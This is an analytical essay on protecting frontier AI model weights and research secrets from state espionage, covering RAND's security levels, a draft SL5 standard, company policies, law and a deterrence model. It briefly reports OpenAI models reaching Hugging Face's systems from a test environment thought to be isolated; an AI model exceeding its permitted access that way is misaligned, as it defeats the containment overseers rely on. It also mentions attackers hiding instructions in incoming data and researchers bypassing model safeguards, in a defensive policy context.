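The benefit to a state of stealing a model's weights depends on what it could get without stealing them. Suppose a government values a frontier model at 100, and its companies can already get 70 of that by distilling the model through its public interface. Stealing the weights then adds 30. If better defenses reduce what distillation yields to 20, stealing adds 80, even though the theft is no easier and the model is no better. These numbers are invented, but closing the legal gray zone around distillation could make theft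 more attractive in the same way.

Distillation may be getting harder. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI missed its November date for a new flagship model, partly because of American safeguards against distillation. The report relies on an anonymous source for this, and companies that miss deadlines have an incentive to blame others. Z.AI also released a smaller model that month that it says performs as well as much larger ones.

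A second American measure, in force since November 19, limits Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centers. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. The measure probably makes stealing weights more valuable relative to distillation, which requires enough computing power to train a new model rather than just run a finished one.

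The argument is weaker because the people who distill models are mostly not the people who would steal them. An AI company that can no longer distill can't order an intelligence service to break in, although East German firms did ask the Stasi for particular chips. There is no public evidence that Chinese AI companies make such requests.

Distillation can also make stolen weights more valuable. A thief could use the stolen model as a teacher and read all of its reasoning, and the developer could not cut off access. So a state whose companies are good at distilling may still want the weights, especially those of a model that nobody can buy access to.

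These points make the size of the effect hard to guess, but the effect remains. They don't justify tolerating distillation, because it is already happening, while the theft of weights is still only a possibility. But they suggest that a company making its public interface harder to copy from should protect its weights better at the same time.

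## What would it take to keep a state's spies out?

A company that wants to protect its weights better has to decide which attackers it wants to stop. Defenses that stop a lone hacker won't stop an intelligence service, and those that might are expensive and slow everyone down. In 2024 RAND introduced a scale for making this choice, drawing on interviews with about thirty experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It divides attackers into five classes, OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"), and matches each with a security level, SL1 to SL5, at which a company could probably stop them.

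### Five classes of attacker

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers | Level needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyists | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten professionals, or an insider | Months | $1 million | Large criminal groups, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
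| OC4 | 100 specialists | A year | $10 million | Most leading state hacking groups | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The strongest states, on their top priorities | SL5 |

An OC5 operation has a hundred times the budget of an OC4 operation. According to RAND, the leading cyber powers can run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, but they run only a handful at OC5. The protection a model needs therefore depends on how badly a state wants it. A company at SL4 would probably stop a routine attempt to steal its weights, but not one that a leading power had made a top priority.

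The budgets also make states look weaker than they are, because each covers only one operation. A state already has hacking tools, agents and access to communications networks. It might spend $500,000 finding a flaw in a popular web browser, but it can then use the flaw against many targets, so the cost of attacking one more company is small.

### Thirty-eight ways in

RAND listed 38 methods, or attack vectors, that could help a thief reach a model's weights, and sorted them into nine groups:

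- running unauthorized code, often by exploiting a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about
- stealing or guessing passwords and other credentials
- breaking the system that controls access
- going around that system, for example by finding a less protected copy of the weights
- exploiting weaknesses specific to AI, such as flaws in machine-learning software
- getting unusual access to data or networks, for example by picking up the faint radio signals that computers give off
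- entering the building, by anything from a planted device to an armed break-in
- compromising a supplier
- recruiting, blackmailing or planting an employee

Attackers have already used most of these methods against real targets, and some are cheap. One USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a computer cost $180.

Recruiting an employee is easier than it sounds, because spies don't have to reveal who they work for. A spy could pose as a transparency campaigner to an employee who thinks the company is too secretive, or as a worried scientist to one who thinks AI is advancing too fast. An employee who doesn't recognize the approach as espionage won't know to report it.

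Experts rated how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, assuming the target was an average technology company. They judged eight methods infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A company that prepares only for criminals might therefore overlook all eight. The experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about strong ones, which is unsurprising, since states rarely reveal their best operations.

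Spies need only one method of attack to work, so strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another. A company gains little from perfect encryption if a researcher has left an old copy of the weights on an unprotected server.

### From SL3 to SL5

SL1 and SL2 are mostly ordinary good practice, such as installing updates promptly, requiring a second proof of identity at login, and keeping the weights on servers rather than laptops. Neither level protects against a dishonest employee.

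At SL3 the company assumes that an attacker may already be inside. It reduces the number of people who can reach the weights, and makes everyone else use the model through software that doesn't let them copy the weights. It also needs two independent layers of security, so that one failure doesn't expose the weights.

At SL4 the company can no longer rely on software for its most important protections, because a state may know of flaws in any program the company uses. It has to build those protections into hardware, including a limit on how fast data can leave the system that stores the weights. Ordinary encryption protects the weights in storage, but a computer has to decrypt them to run the model. The company therefore also needs confidential computing, in which a chip decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that the rest of the machine can't read. SL4 also calls for four independent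 layers of security, vetting of investors, and occasional tests of employees' integrity.

At SL5 the weights sit on a completely isolated network, except for copies in use by customers. Nobody works near them unsupervised. The company writes its own software and makes its own hardware, or gets them from an extremely reliable supplier. If an important system breaks, engineers may not plug in an outside device to repair it, even if the service stays down. SL5 also requires eight independent layers of security.

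Layers are valuable because their effects multiply. If an attacker has an even chance of getting through each one, two layers let through one attempt in four, and eight let through one in 256. But this works only if the layers are independent. If one administrator's password opens all eight, an attacker with an even chance of stealing that password has an even chance of getting the weights.

In 2024 RAND said that SL5 was "currently not possible." It thought nobody could use products then on the market to defend an internet-connected system against a determined, capable state. Companies would need new devices that run a model without exposing its weights, and in some cases would have to change how they built data centers, which takes years. They would probably also need help from national security agencies.

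The experts disagreed most about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some insisted that only a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others thought so low a limit was unnecessary or unworkable. Nobody can settle these disputes by experiment, because no company has publicly tested an SL5 system against a real intelligence service. A fairly small group of people also wrote much of the literature. Sella Nevo, for example, was an author of the 2024 study, the 2026 study of algorithmic secrets and *AI Security Priorities*, so agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it looks. *AI Security Priorities* ranks confidential computing and a tamper-proof module for weights among the ten most important priorities.

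### A draft standard for the top level

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wrote a first draft of detailed requirements for SL5 in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project founded in March 2025 that brings together engineers from AI companies, data center operators and former officials. They thank the security chief of OpenAI and the deputy security chief of Anthropic, though this doesn't mean either endorses the draft.

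The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore focuses on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips. It assumes an attacker in OC5, RAND's strongest category.

Thiergart and colleagues also mainly have in mind a company whose models do most of its AI research, so that its best model earns more by working internally than by serving customers. This assumption matters because their network has no outside connections, so the company couldn't sell access to a model kept there.

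Within the isolated network, the weights stay in smaller areas with stricter controls, called Weight Enclaves. Each enclave is in a single building and runs only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed. Researchers can't write and test code there interactively, as they normally would. The AI models can design experiments inside the enclave, but the experiments run outside it, on machines that can't read the weights.

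The buildings follow the rules for rooms where American officials handle top-secret intelligence. They have no windows unless safety rules require them, and they allow no wireless devices. Visitors pass through two interlocking doors so that nobody can slip in behind an employee. The racks that hold the weights need shielding that cuts escaping radio signals to a ten-billionth of their power.

The draft divides staff into five tiers. Only people in the top tier may enter the protected areas without an escort, and at least two of them must be there at all times. All employees fill in a private version of the questionnaire the US government uses for security clearances. People in the higher tiers must also report foreign contacts, give notice of travel and accept restrictions on their work after they leave. The company rechecks people in the top tier every 13 months.

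The chips have to protect the weights even if an attacker controls the computer around them. Each chip must keep that computer out of its memory, encrypt what it sends to other chips, refuse unsigned code and resist physical tampering. Current chips don't do all of this. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, partly depends on the computer's main processor to isolate its memory, and commercial designs generally don't account for physical attacks. Chipmakers need years to add such features, so AI companies have to ask for them before the design is final.

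### How long does it take to send the weights?

Thiergart and colleagues also want hardware that limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so that even if every other protection failed, a thief could send the weights out only very slowly. They don't give a figure for the limit. At 100,000 bits per second, for example, it would take about five years to send the two-terabyte file (16 trillion bits) of a trillion-weight model.

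| Speed of the connection | Weights (2 terabytes) | Training code (10 megabytes) | Ten pages of notes (20 kilobytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | Under a second | Under a second |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | Under a second | Under a second |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 80 seconds | Under a second |
| 100 kilobits per second | 5 years | 13 minutes | 2 seconds |
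| 10 kilobits per second | 51 years | 2.2 hours | 16 seconds |

The cap only has to make the theft take longer than the model stays valuable. A thief could shorten the wait by rounding each weight to four bits, which would make the model somewhat worse but shrink the file to a quarter of its size. Sending the smaller file at 100 kilobits per second would still take about 15 months, and by then the company would probably have a better model.

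A cap does almost nothing to protect algorithmic secrets. Even the slowest connection in the table could transmit ten pages of notes in 16 seconds, and a company that blocked transfers that small could hardly use its model.

The company can't set the cap so low that it blocks the model's answers. Text takes about four bytes per token, so if each copy of a model writes 50 tokens a second, a connection of 100 kilobits per second can carry the output of roughly 60 copies. A company running 10,000 copies would need 16 megabits per second. At that speed, a spy could send out two terabytes in under twelve days.

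This calculation helps explain why RAND's experts disagreed fiercely about limits on output. Some considered them excellent protection that would hardly affect legitimate use, while others thought they would be ineffective and do legitimate use great harm. Either side could be right, depending on how much the company needs to send out. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the cap works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to cross the boundary. They suggest sending out only the model's conclusions and keeping its reasoning inside. If nine-tenths of the output were reasoning, the laboratory with 10,000 copies could lower its cap to 1.6 megabits per second, and the theft would take nearly four months. Even to go that fast, a thief would have to use the whole cap and crowd out all the company's own traffic, which somebody would surely notice.

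The cap applies only to data sent over the network. A person who carries a drive out of the building gets around it, so the company still needs the guards, the interlocking doors and the rule that nobody works alone.

### What the draft leaves open

The same cap complicates distributed training, in which data centers in different places train one model together. They have to keep exchanging updates, which can be as large as the model itself. Under the draft, no network may connect two enclaves directly, and anything too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, a form of training in which the sites exchange updates by courier once a day. A courier who delivers two terabytes a day moves as much data as a connection of about 185 megabits per second, but today's methods usually exchange updates far more often than that. Thiergart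 and colleagues don't know whether such training would work, and they concede that their rule might prevent distributed training altogether.

They could relax the rule if long-distance connections were safe enough. The draft already allows encrypted links between sites on the wider isolated network, each with two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the data. The draft also leaves open whether even several such devices in a row would keep out a leading intelligence service.

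A private company can vet staff by checking public records and interviewing references, but Thiergart and colleagues doubt that this is enough to keep out a foreign intelligence service. They suggest that companies may need classified contracts, information from the government or new laws. They leave open how to vet foreign staff to an equal standard, and how closely a company may monitor employees in US states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois.

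An isolated laboratory still needs new data from outside, and an attacker can hide instructions or corrupted examples in it. The draft requires the company to hold such data in a separate area and screen it, but acknowledges that no known screening method reliably stops a sophisticated attacker.

**Certification.** The company's own security chief would certify that its buildings meet the rules. The draft asks whether this gives real assurance. I doubt it does, because the chief works for a company that loses time and money whenever a building fails.

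Government help would also matter in more mundane ways. For instance, the best American encryption devices are available only to the government and its contractors. An essay that shares authors with the 2024 study, published by the American think tank IFP, proposes a national sprint toward SL5.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that companies could build SL5 data centers today with proven technology, using strict partitions and connections that physically carry data in only one direction. These centers would only run finished models, not train new ones. Their software would be fixed and their connections limited, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency services and pilot projects rather than for general use. Somebody still has to produce detailed designs and prototypes. But unless companies change course, they will probably not reach SL5 before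 AI can automate AI research, according to the SL5 Task Force's project page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

### Protecting ideas

A company could protect its weights perfectly and still lose the methods behind them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the 2024 framework to algorithmic secrets. They list 44 attack vectors, of which 38 carry over from weights and six are new. The new ones include watching a screen over somebody's shoulder, learning secrets from former employees, and elicitation, which means getting somebody to reveal a secret in seemingly ordinary conversation. Any of these could be enough to steal an idea, though not two terabytes of weights.

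The study's experts rated attacks that exploit people as highly feasible for every class of attacker. These attacks are the hardest to prevent because they depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. An amateur who can't defeat a chip's encryption can still sit behind a researcher on a train or buy a drink for a recently departed employee. Some other methods, such as using exposed passwords, were also rated feasible for every class.

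Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, aimed at the same five classes of attacker. These levels are meant to work alongside the protection of weights, partly because a thief can learn some of a company's methods from the weights themselves. ISL1 adds very little. The higher levels rely mainly on compartmentalization, which means dividing secrets among groups so that nobody knows more than their job requires. At ISL2 this is an informal habit of telling colleagues only what they need to know. At ISL3 the company lists who belongs to each compartment, labels its documents and bans personal devices for AI research.

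Working under ISL4 is more like working in an intelligence agency. Employees must report certain relationships and get approval for what they publish. They may work remotely only from approved places. They must also take vacations, partly because irregularities tend to surface when the person hiding them is away. The company can plant false details in its documents to help trace leaks, and it separates the compartments with encryption. At ISL5, nobody can belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments or work on the secrets remotely, and some staff may live on site.

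Dividing secrets among groups of staff works well against a spy who wants a whole collection of them. If 400 researchers all know everything, a state has to recruit only one of them. If the company divides them into ten groups of 40, each with its own share of the secrets, that recruit can supply only a tenth of the material. But a short idea can't be divided this way. Forty people still have to know it, and any one of them can repeat it. Klaus Fuchs got the design of the bomb out of Los Alamos despite its guards, fences and censored mail.

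A coding assistant that can read all of a company's code may accidentally reveal a secret from one compartment to somebody in another. At ISL4 the company therefore stops using assistants that run on outside servers. An assistant on the company's own servers could still cause the same leak unless its access were limited by compartment, and it would then have less of the code to work from.

### What protection costs research

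Protecting weights is expensive, but much of the cost goes into buildings, chips and software. Most researchers don't need to read the weights file. They can ask the model questions or run experiments through a restricted interface, and still discuss the results with anyone in the company. The main exceptions are people who train models or study their inner workings, who would have to wait for approval before running code near the weights. That delay could be a serious burden on a fast-moving project.

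Protecting ideas interferes with research more directly, because researchers make progress partly by telling one another what they have tried. Somebody working on training data may solve a problem that is holding up the people designing the model, but only if each group knows what the other is doing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security and productivity to conflict more over ideas than over weights, and they think the ban on belonging to several compartments would be especially hard for AI research. A company that imposed travel limits and onsite living might also lose its best people, and their ideas, to a rival that didn't.

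The experts consulted mostly agreed that strict measures would be effective and costly, but disagreed about whether the secrets justified them. Their views on physical protections, such as rooms shielded against eavesdropping, depended on their background. Most of those from intelligence agencies considered these protections essential against a state, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were necessary or worth the money.

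It can therefore make sense for a company to protect its weights more strictly than its ideas, for example at SL4 and ISL2 respectively. But a state's spies who couldn't copy the weights could still recruit people who know how to make the next model. For a country that already has good engineers and plenty of chips, that might be nearly as useful.

Strong network security could thus push a state toward recruiting insiders, which is more clearly unlawful because an officer who recruits an engineer in San Francisco is acting on American territory. But the state could avoid much of this legal difficulty by having the officer meet the engineer at a conference in another country.

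## How well are AI companies protected, and what obliges them to do more?

No leading AI company has unconditionally promised to stop a determined state from stealing its weights. The companies have published firm commitments, targets they may miss, and recommendations they will follow only if their rivals do. Most of the relevant law requires companies to describe their security rather than reach a particular level of it.

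### What the companies promise

Anthropic has published the most detail. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company's own commitments include maintaining or improving a set of safeguards called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which it hopes will protect its weights well against most attackers.

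That promise mostly doesn't cover spies. The October 2024 edition of the policy had already excluded state hackers who specifically target the company. In May 2025, Anthropic also excluded sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that the dangers ASL-3 was meant to address didn't depend much on theft. One such danger was that large numbers of people would get a model's help with biological weapons, which is more likely to happen if someone finds a way around the safeguards than if someone steals the model. This is a sensible argument about terrorists, but it doesn't address a state that wants the model for itself.

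Anthropic includes SL4, the level that would probably stop a leading state's routine operations, only in its recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends roughly that level for models that could replace the rare experts needed to invent new biological weapons and for models that could automate AI research, but says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated on October 19, 2026, sets targets that the company treats as public goals, not hard commitments. The main security target is to complete a strong majority of a long list of improvements by July 1, 2027. But according to the roadmap, Anthropic's models could plausibly automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. The point at which the company recommends SL4 could therefore arrive months before the target date, and meeting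 the target wouldn't guarantee SL4.

Anthropic has also experimented with the isolated networks that SL5 would require. In May 2026, it doubted that they were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. It still built a prototype and ran workloads in it to find out how much isolation would reduce productivity. The October update reports that the prototype is finished but gives no figure for the reduction. The prototype lacked matching physical security because the company prioritized other work.

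Anthropic now plans to run some finished models in isolated environments "in the near future." Isolating research is harder, because research constantly needs new code and data.

Other developers have published less about who they are defending against:

- **OpenAI.** Its Preparedness Framework requires extra security for a model that has reached "Critical" capability, its highest level, or that OpenAI expects to reach it. This applies during development, even if the model never leaves the company. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from mid-2026, complains that the details of these measures are vague or missing.
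- **Google DeepMind.** The September 2025 edition of its Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's scale. It recommends about SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that automate it. Google may not follow these recommendations if other companies don't.
- **Meta.** Its 2025 framework limits access to a model of critical risk to a small number of experts. It promises protection against hacking as far as this is technically feasible and commercially practicable.
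- **xAI, now SpaceXAI.** Its August 2025 framework claims enough security to stop a motivated thief who is not a state.
- **Chinese developers.** In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a set of safety commitments that mention the security of data and infrastructure in general terms. Some of these developers have less to guard because they publish their weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3 in July 2026. But they still have training methods and unreleased models to protect.

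These documents also leave companies much discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 frameworks would have scored 54 percent.

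The scores cover risk management in general, not just theft, and they measure what companies wrote rather than what they do. A company with a low score may still have well-defended servers. But outsiders can't hold a company to much when it says only that it "may consider" an important step.

### How secure are they in practice?

*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly SL3, enough to stop criminal gangs but not states. The essay doesn't explain its method, but the estimate fits the security reviews that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3. The companies have taken some steps toward SL4. Anthropic, for instance, has computers that run only approved programs, and it limits how fast data can leave its network, although it enforces that limit through the network rather than through hardware, as SL4 calls for.

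Known breaches at the two companies have been less serious than a theft of weights. In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details from employees' discussions of the company's technology. The New York Times, which revealed the break-in in July 2024, reported that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The hacker may have learned some algorithmic secrets but did not get any weights. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023 but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

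In April 2026, Anthropic released its Mythos Preview model to a limited group of organizations. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that an unauthorized group reached the model the same day through access that Anthropic had given to an outside contractor. The group could use the model, but there is no report that it copied the weights. A month earlier, Anthropic had revealed information about the model too soon by misconfiguring its website software, and had then accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, which is a programming application and not a model.

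None of these incidents appears to have involved a state. They were mostly failures of ordinary care, and a company that can't control a contractor's access is unlikely to keep out a professional intelligence service. But a company can make mistakes with its website and still guard its weights carefully.

Isolation can fail too. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI's models got into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, from a test environment that OpenAI had believed was isolated. Nobody stole OpenAI's weights, but a spy might be able to use the same kind of gap to send the weights out.

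### Who pays for security, and who benefits?

A company that tightens its security pays the full cost but gets only part of the benefit. Suppose better security would cost a company $3 billion in equipment and lost time, and would cut the chance of a theft from 20 percent to 10 percent. A theft would cost the company $10 billion and everyone else $90 billion, for example because the thief used the model to attack other countries' computers. On average, the extra security would save the world $10 billion, but only $1 billion of that would go to the company, which would therefore lose money by buying it. These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever most of the harm falls on outsiders.

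Much of it probably would, since the company can go on selling its model after a theft.

Competition makes the problem worse. Strict security slows research, so a company that adopts it may fall behind one that doesn't. Even perfect security at one company may achieve little, because a state that would be satisfied with either of two equally good models can try to steal the other one.

Anthropic gives a similar reason for separating its own plans from its recommendations. Its earlier policy promised to reduce the risks from its models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. It now argues that if careful developers stopped to improve safety while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. This is a fair description of the problem, but every company can use it as a reason to wait for the others.

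Money is probably not the main obstacle, since investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026. Time and staff are harder to replace. *Closing the AI Security Gap* suggests that companies start by securing the models they use internally, which may be more capable than those they sell or may lack the usual safeguards. It also suggests asking employees which restrictions they could tolerate, because rules that make the work unbearable are unlikely to last.

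### Legal duties in Europe, California and New York

The European Union has the most specific rules. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the models and the buildings and machines that hold them. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

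Companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The code explains what adequate protection involves:

- The company must state which attackers it aims to stop. These must include outside attackers who are not states, insiders and "other expected threat actors."
- It must keep track of every copy of its unreleased weights, encrypt them and limit who can reach them.
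- It must screen people who have access to the weights, and have outsiders test its security.
- It must report a serious breach, including the exfiltration of weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning about it.

The phrase "other expected threat actors" could cover foreign intelligence services, and a leading AI company could hardly claim not to expect them. But the code doesn't require companies to reach a particular RAND level. It also exempts a model from the security rules if anyone can already download a more capable one, so as open models improve, more of the models behind the frontier could become exempt. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign still have to comply with the Act.

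California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorized changes or transfer by insiders or outsiders, but the law doesn't set a minimum level of protection. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it's unclear what counts as a violation. The threat of fines may encourage companies to make weaker, vaguer promises that are harder to break.

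SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California, normally within 15 days. But a theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury. A foreign state that stole a model and used it to read intercepted messages would probably cause neither. An American company that discovered the theft might therefore have to tell EU officials but not California.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, originally came closer to covering such a theft. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 made the theft of weights a reportable incident if it clearly increased the risk of a catastrophe. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. The New York act still has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents (72 hours) and larger fines for repeated violations (up to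 $3 million).

### What Washington has done

The federal government has mostly asked companies to cooperate. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), makes it American policy to protect intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries," but it doesn't require AI companies to protect their weights. Kurosaki cited an executive order from that month as evidence that Washington prioritizes defending AI systems. However, the June 2 order directs agencies to defend mainly the government's own systems.

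The order also sets up a voluntary program for developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a powerful model before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government has to protect the models it receives from hackers and insiders. The order explicitly does not authorize a mandatory license for releasing new models.

On September 29, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord also covers protections against unintended access to systems (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*). "Unintended access" may refer more to AI models getting into other companies' computers, which OpenAI failed to prevent in July, than to spies getting into AI companies.

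A bill introduced in Congress in June 2025, the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, would have the National Security Agency write a guide to protecting advanced AI from theft by foreign states, but companies would not have to follow it. In the defense authorization act of December 2025, Congress told the Pentagon to develop cyber and physical security requirements for the AI it buys. A company could avoid these requirements by declining the contract, though few would want to lose such a large customer.

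### Export controls on weights

An export control forbids a company to send something abroad without a license, but it doesn't set a standard for guarding it. It also has little effect on a foreign spy, who is already breaking American law. In a theft case, it would be most useful against an insider. Prosecutors could charge an employee who carried controlled weights abroad, and they wouldn't have to prove that he meant to help a foreign government. The espionage case against Linwei Ding failed on that point.

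The United States first listed weights as a controlled item in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that this rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, covered unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the category for weights stayed in the regulations until a new rule deleted it on November 19, 2026. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the government never enforced the old rule.

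The government can still control a particular company's models. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could access its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the government acted after hearing that researchers had bypassed the models' safeguards and gained access to dangerous hacking abilities. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it turned the models off for everyone.

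Two weeks later, the department exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and some trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos. It lifted the controls altogether on June 30, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

The episode concerned who could use the models, not who could steal them, and the law treats these differently. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that giving a foreigner the weights probably counts as releasing controlled technology. Letting a foreigner query the model over the internet may not, because the user never sees the weights. The proposed Remote Access Security Act would let the government control remote access, which suggests its sponsors doubted the government already had that power.

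With the category for weights gone, no published rule identifies frontier model weights as needing a license. This also weakens one argument the United States could make after a theft, that its export controls prove how seriously it takes the loss. A foreign lawyer could reply that the United States never enforced its only general control on weights and then abolished it.

### Objections to government involvement

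Critics of government control can cite the June letter as a good example. Commerce acted without warning or published criteria, and cut off users in allied countries along with everyone else. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and were not required to, according to S&P Global (2026). AI companies may need the government's help to reach SL5, but close involvement in their security would give the government more opportunities to control their business.

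Foreign customers may react as well. Woodward and Rogoyski compare frontier models with GPS, the American satellite navigation system. The United States could deny others the service, so Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. If the US government treats models as state secrets, other countries will have more reason to build their own or, if they can't, to steal one.

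The government also has a poor record of protecting its own secrets, as the theft of its personnel records showed. But it has knowledge that companies lack, including classified information about which foreign services are targeting them and how.

Detailed rules could go out of date quickly. Anthropic says it stopped writing specific lists of controls for future models because they proved too rigid. It now prefers to require a strong argument that certain kinds of attackers would fail. But somebody has to judge that argument, and a regulator without much technical expertise might accept a bad one.

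A duty to report thefts would avoid most of these problems. Companies would have to tell the federal government, in confidence, whenever they suspected that someone had copied a frontier model's weights, even if no one had been harmed. They would still decide how to protect the weights. Reporting wouldn't make theft harder, but the government would be more likely to learn of a theft before a foreign product's performance raised suspicion.

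## How much does the law affect a state's decision to steal?

Better security makes a state's theft less likely to succeed, and a duty to report thefts would make the state more likely to be blamed. A simple formula shows how these changes combine with the penalties. It assumes that a government values a theft in money, as a company values an investment. No government does exactly that, but the formula helps show when a bigger penalty would change the decision.

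### When does a theft pay?

A theft pays if pV − C − qS is above zero, where:

- p is the chance of success
- V is the value of the stolen model to the thief, beyond the best it could get without stealing
- C is the cost of the operation
- q is the chance that the victim blames the thief
- S is the cost of the penalties that follow

Suppose V is $5 billion, C is $100 million, q is 0.5 and S is $200 million. These figures are illustrative, though C lies between the budgets RAND gives for a state's routine operations ($10 million) and its top priorities ($1 billion).

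| Chance of success | Payoff if S is $200 million | Payoff if S is $400 million |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $1.3 billion | $1.2 billion |
| 5% | $50 million | −$50 million |
| 1% | −$150 million | −$250 million |

Doubling the penalty has little effect on a state's decision to steal when security is weak. When the chance of success is 5 percent, the same doubling turns a small expected gain into a small expected loss, so it may deter the theft.

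With these figures, doubling the penalty deters a state only if its chance of success is between 4 and 6 percent, because a lower chance already deters it and a higher chance makes the theft worthwhile despite the doubled penalty. Deterring a state with a 30 percent chance would take a penalty of $2.8 billion, fourteen times the original. So penalties matter most when security is strong enough to bring the theft close to breaking even. OpenAI and Anthropic, which are at or below SL3, probably don't have security that strong.

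A smaller prize also makes penalties matter more. If V were only $1 billion, a thief with a 30 percent chance of success would expect to gain $100 million, and doubling the penalty would eliminate that gain. The prize may be small because anyone can download models nearly as good as the best ones. *situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), a forum post that grades the predictions of a well-known 2024 essay, puts the best open models three to six months behind the frontier. It argues that securing weights therefore "buys time, not denial." A commenter replied that open models are much further behind.

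However, three months can be very valuable if the model has made a discovery that nobody else has made. Faisal reports that on December 2, 2026, the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption. An intelligence service that stole such a discovery, or a model able to repeat it, might be able to read other governments' secrets until they changed their codes, which would be far more useful to it than having a slightly better model.

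### What the formula leaves out

A state can try more than once. Suppose $80 million of the first operation's cost pays for tools that the spies can reuse. With a 5 percent chance of success and the doubled penalty, the first attempt loses $50 million on average, but each later attempt costs only $20 million and has an average net gain of $30 million. After three attempts, the campaign comes out slightly ahead on average. This assumes that the company learns nothing from the earlier attempts, which is more likely if it never notices them.

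The people who decide on a theft may also not suffer the penalties for it. An intelligence agency gets the credit for a stolen model, while sanctions fall on exporters and the foreign ministry handles the expulsions. If the agency ignores the penalties, it will count the attempt that loses the country $50 million as a gain of $150 million.

A government's fear for its survival can matter more than any of these sums. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that other governments may fear that a country with far more powerful AI could threaten their survival, and may accept even a risk of nuclear war to prevent that. Such a government might value the model at $500 billion. A 5 percent chance of getting it would then be worth $25 billion, and a penalty of a few hundred million dollars would do little to deter the theft.

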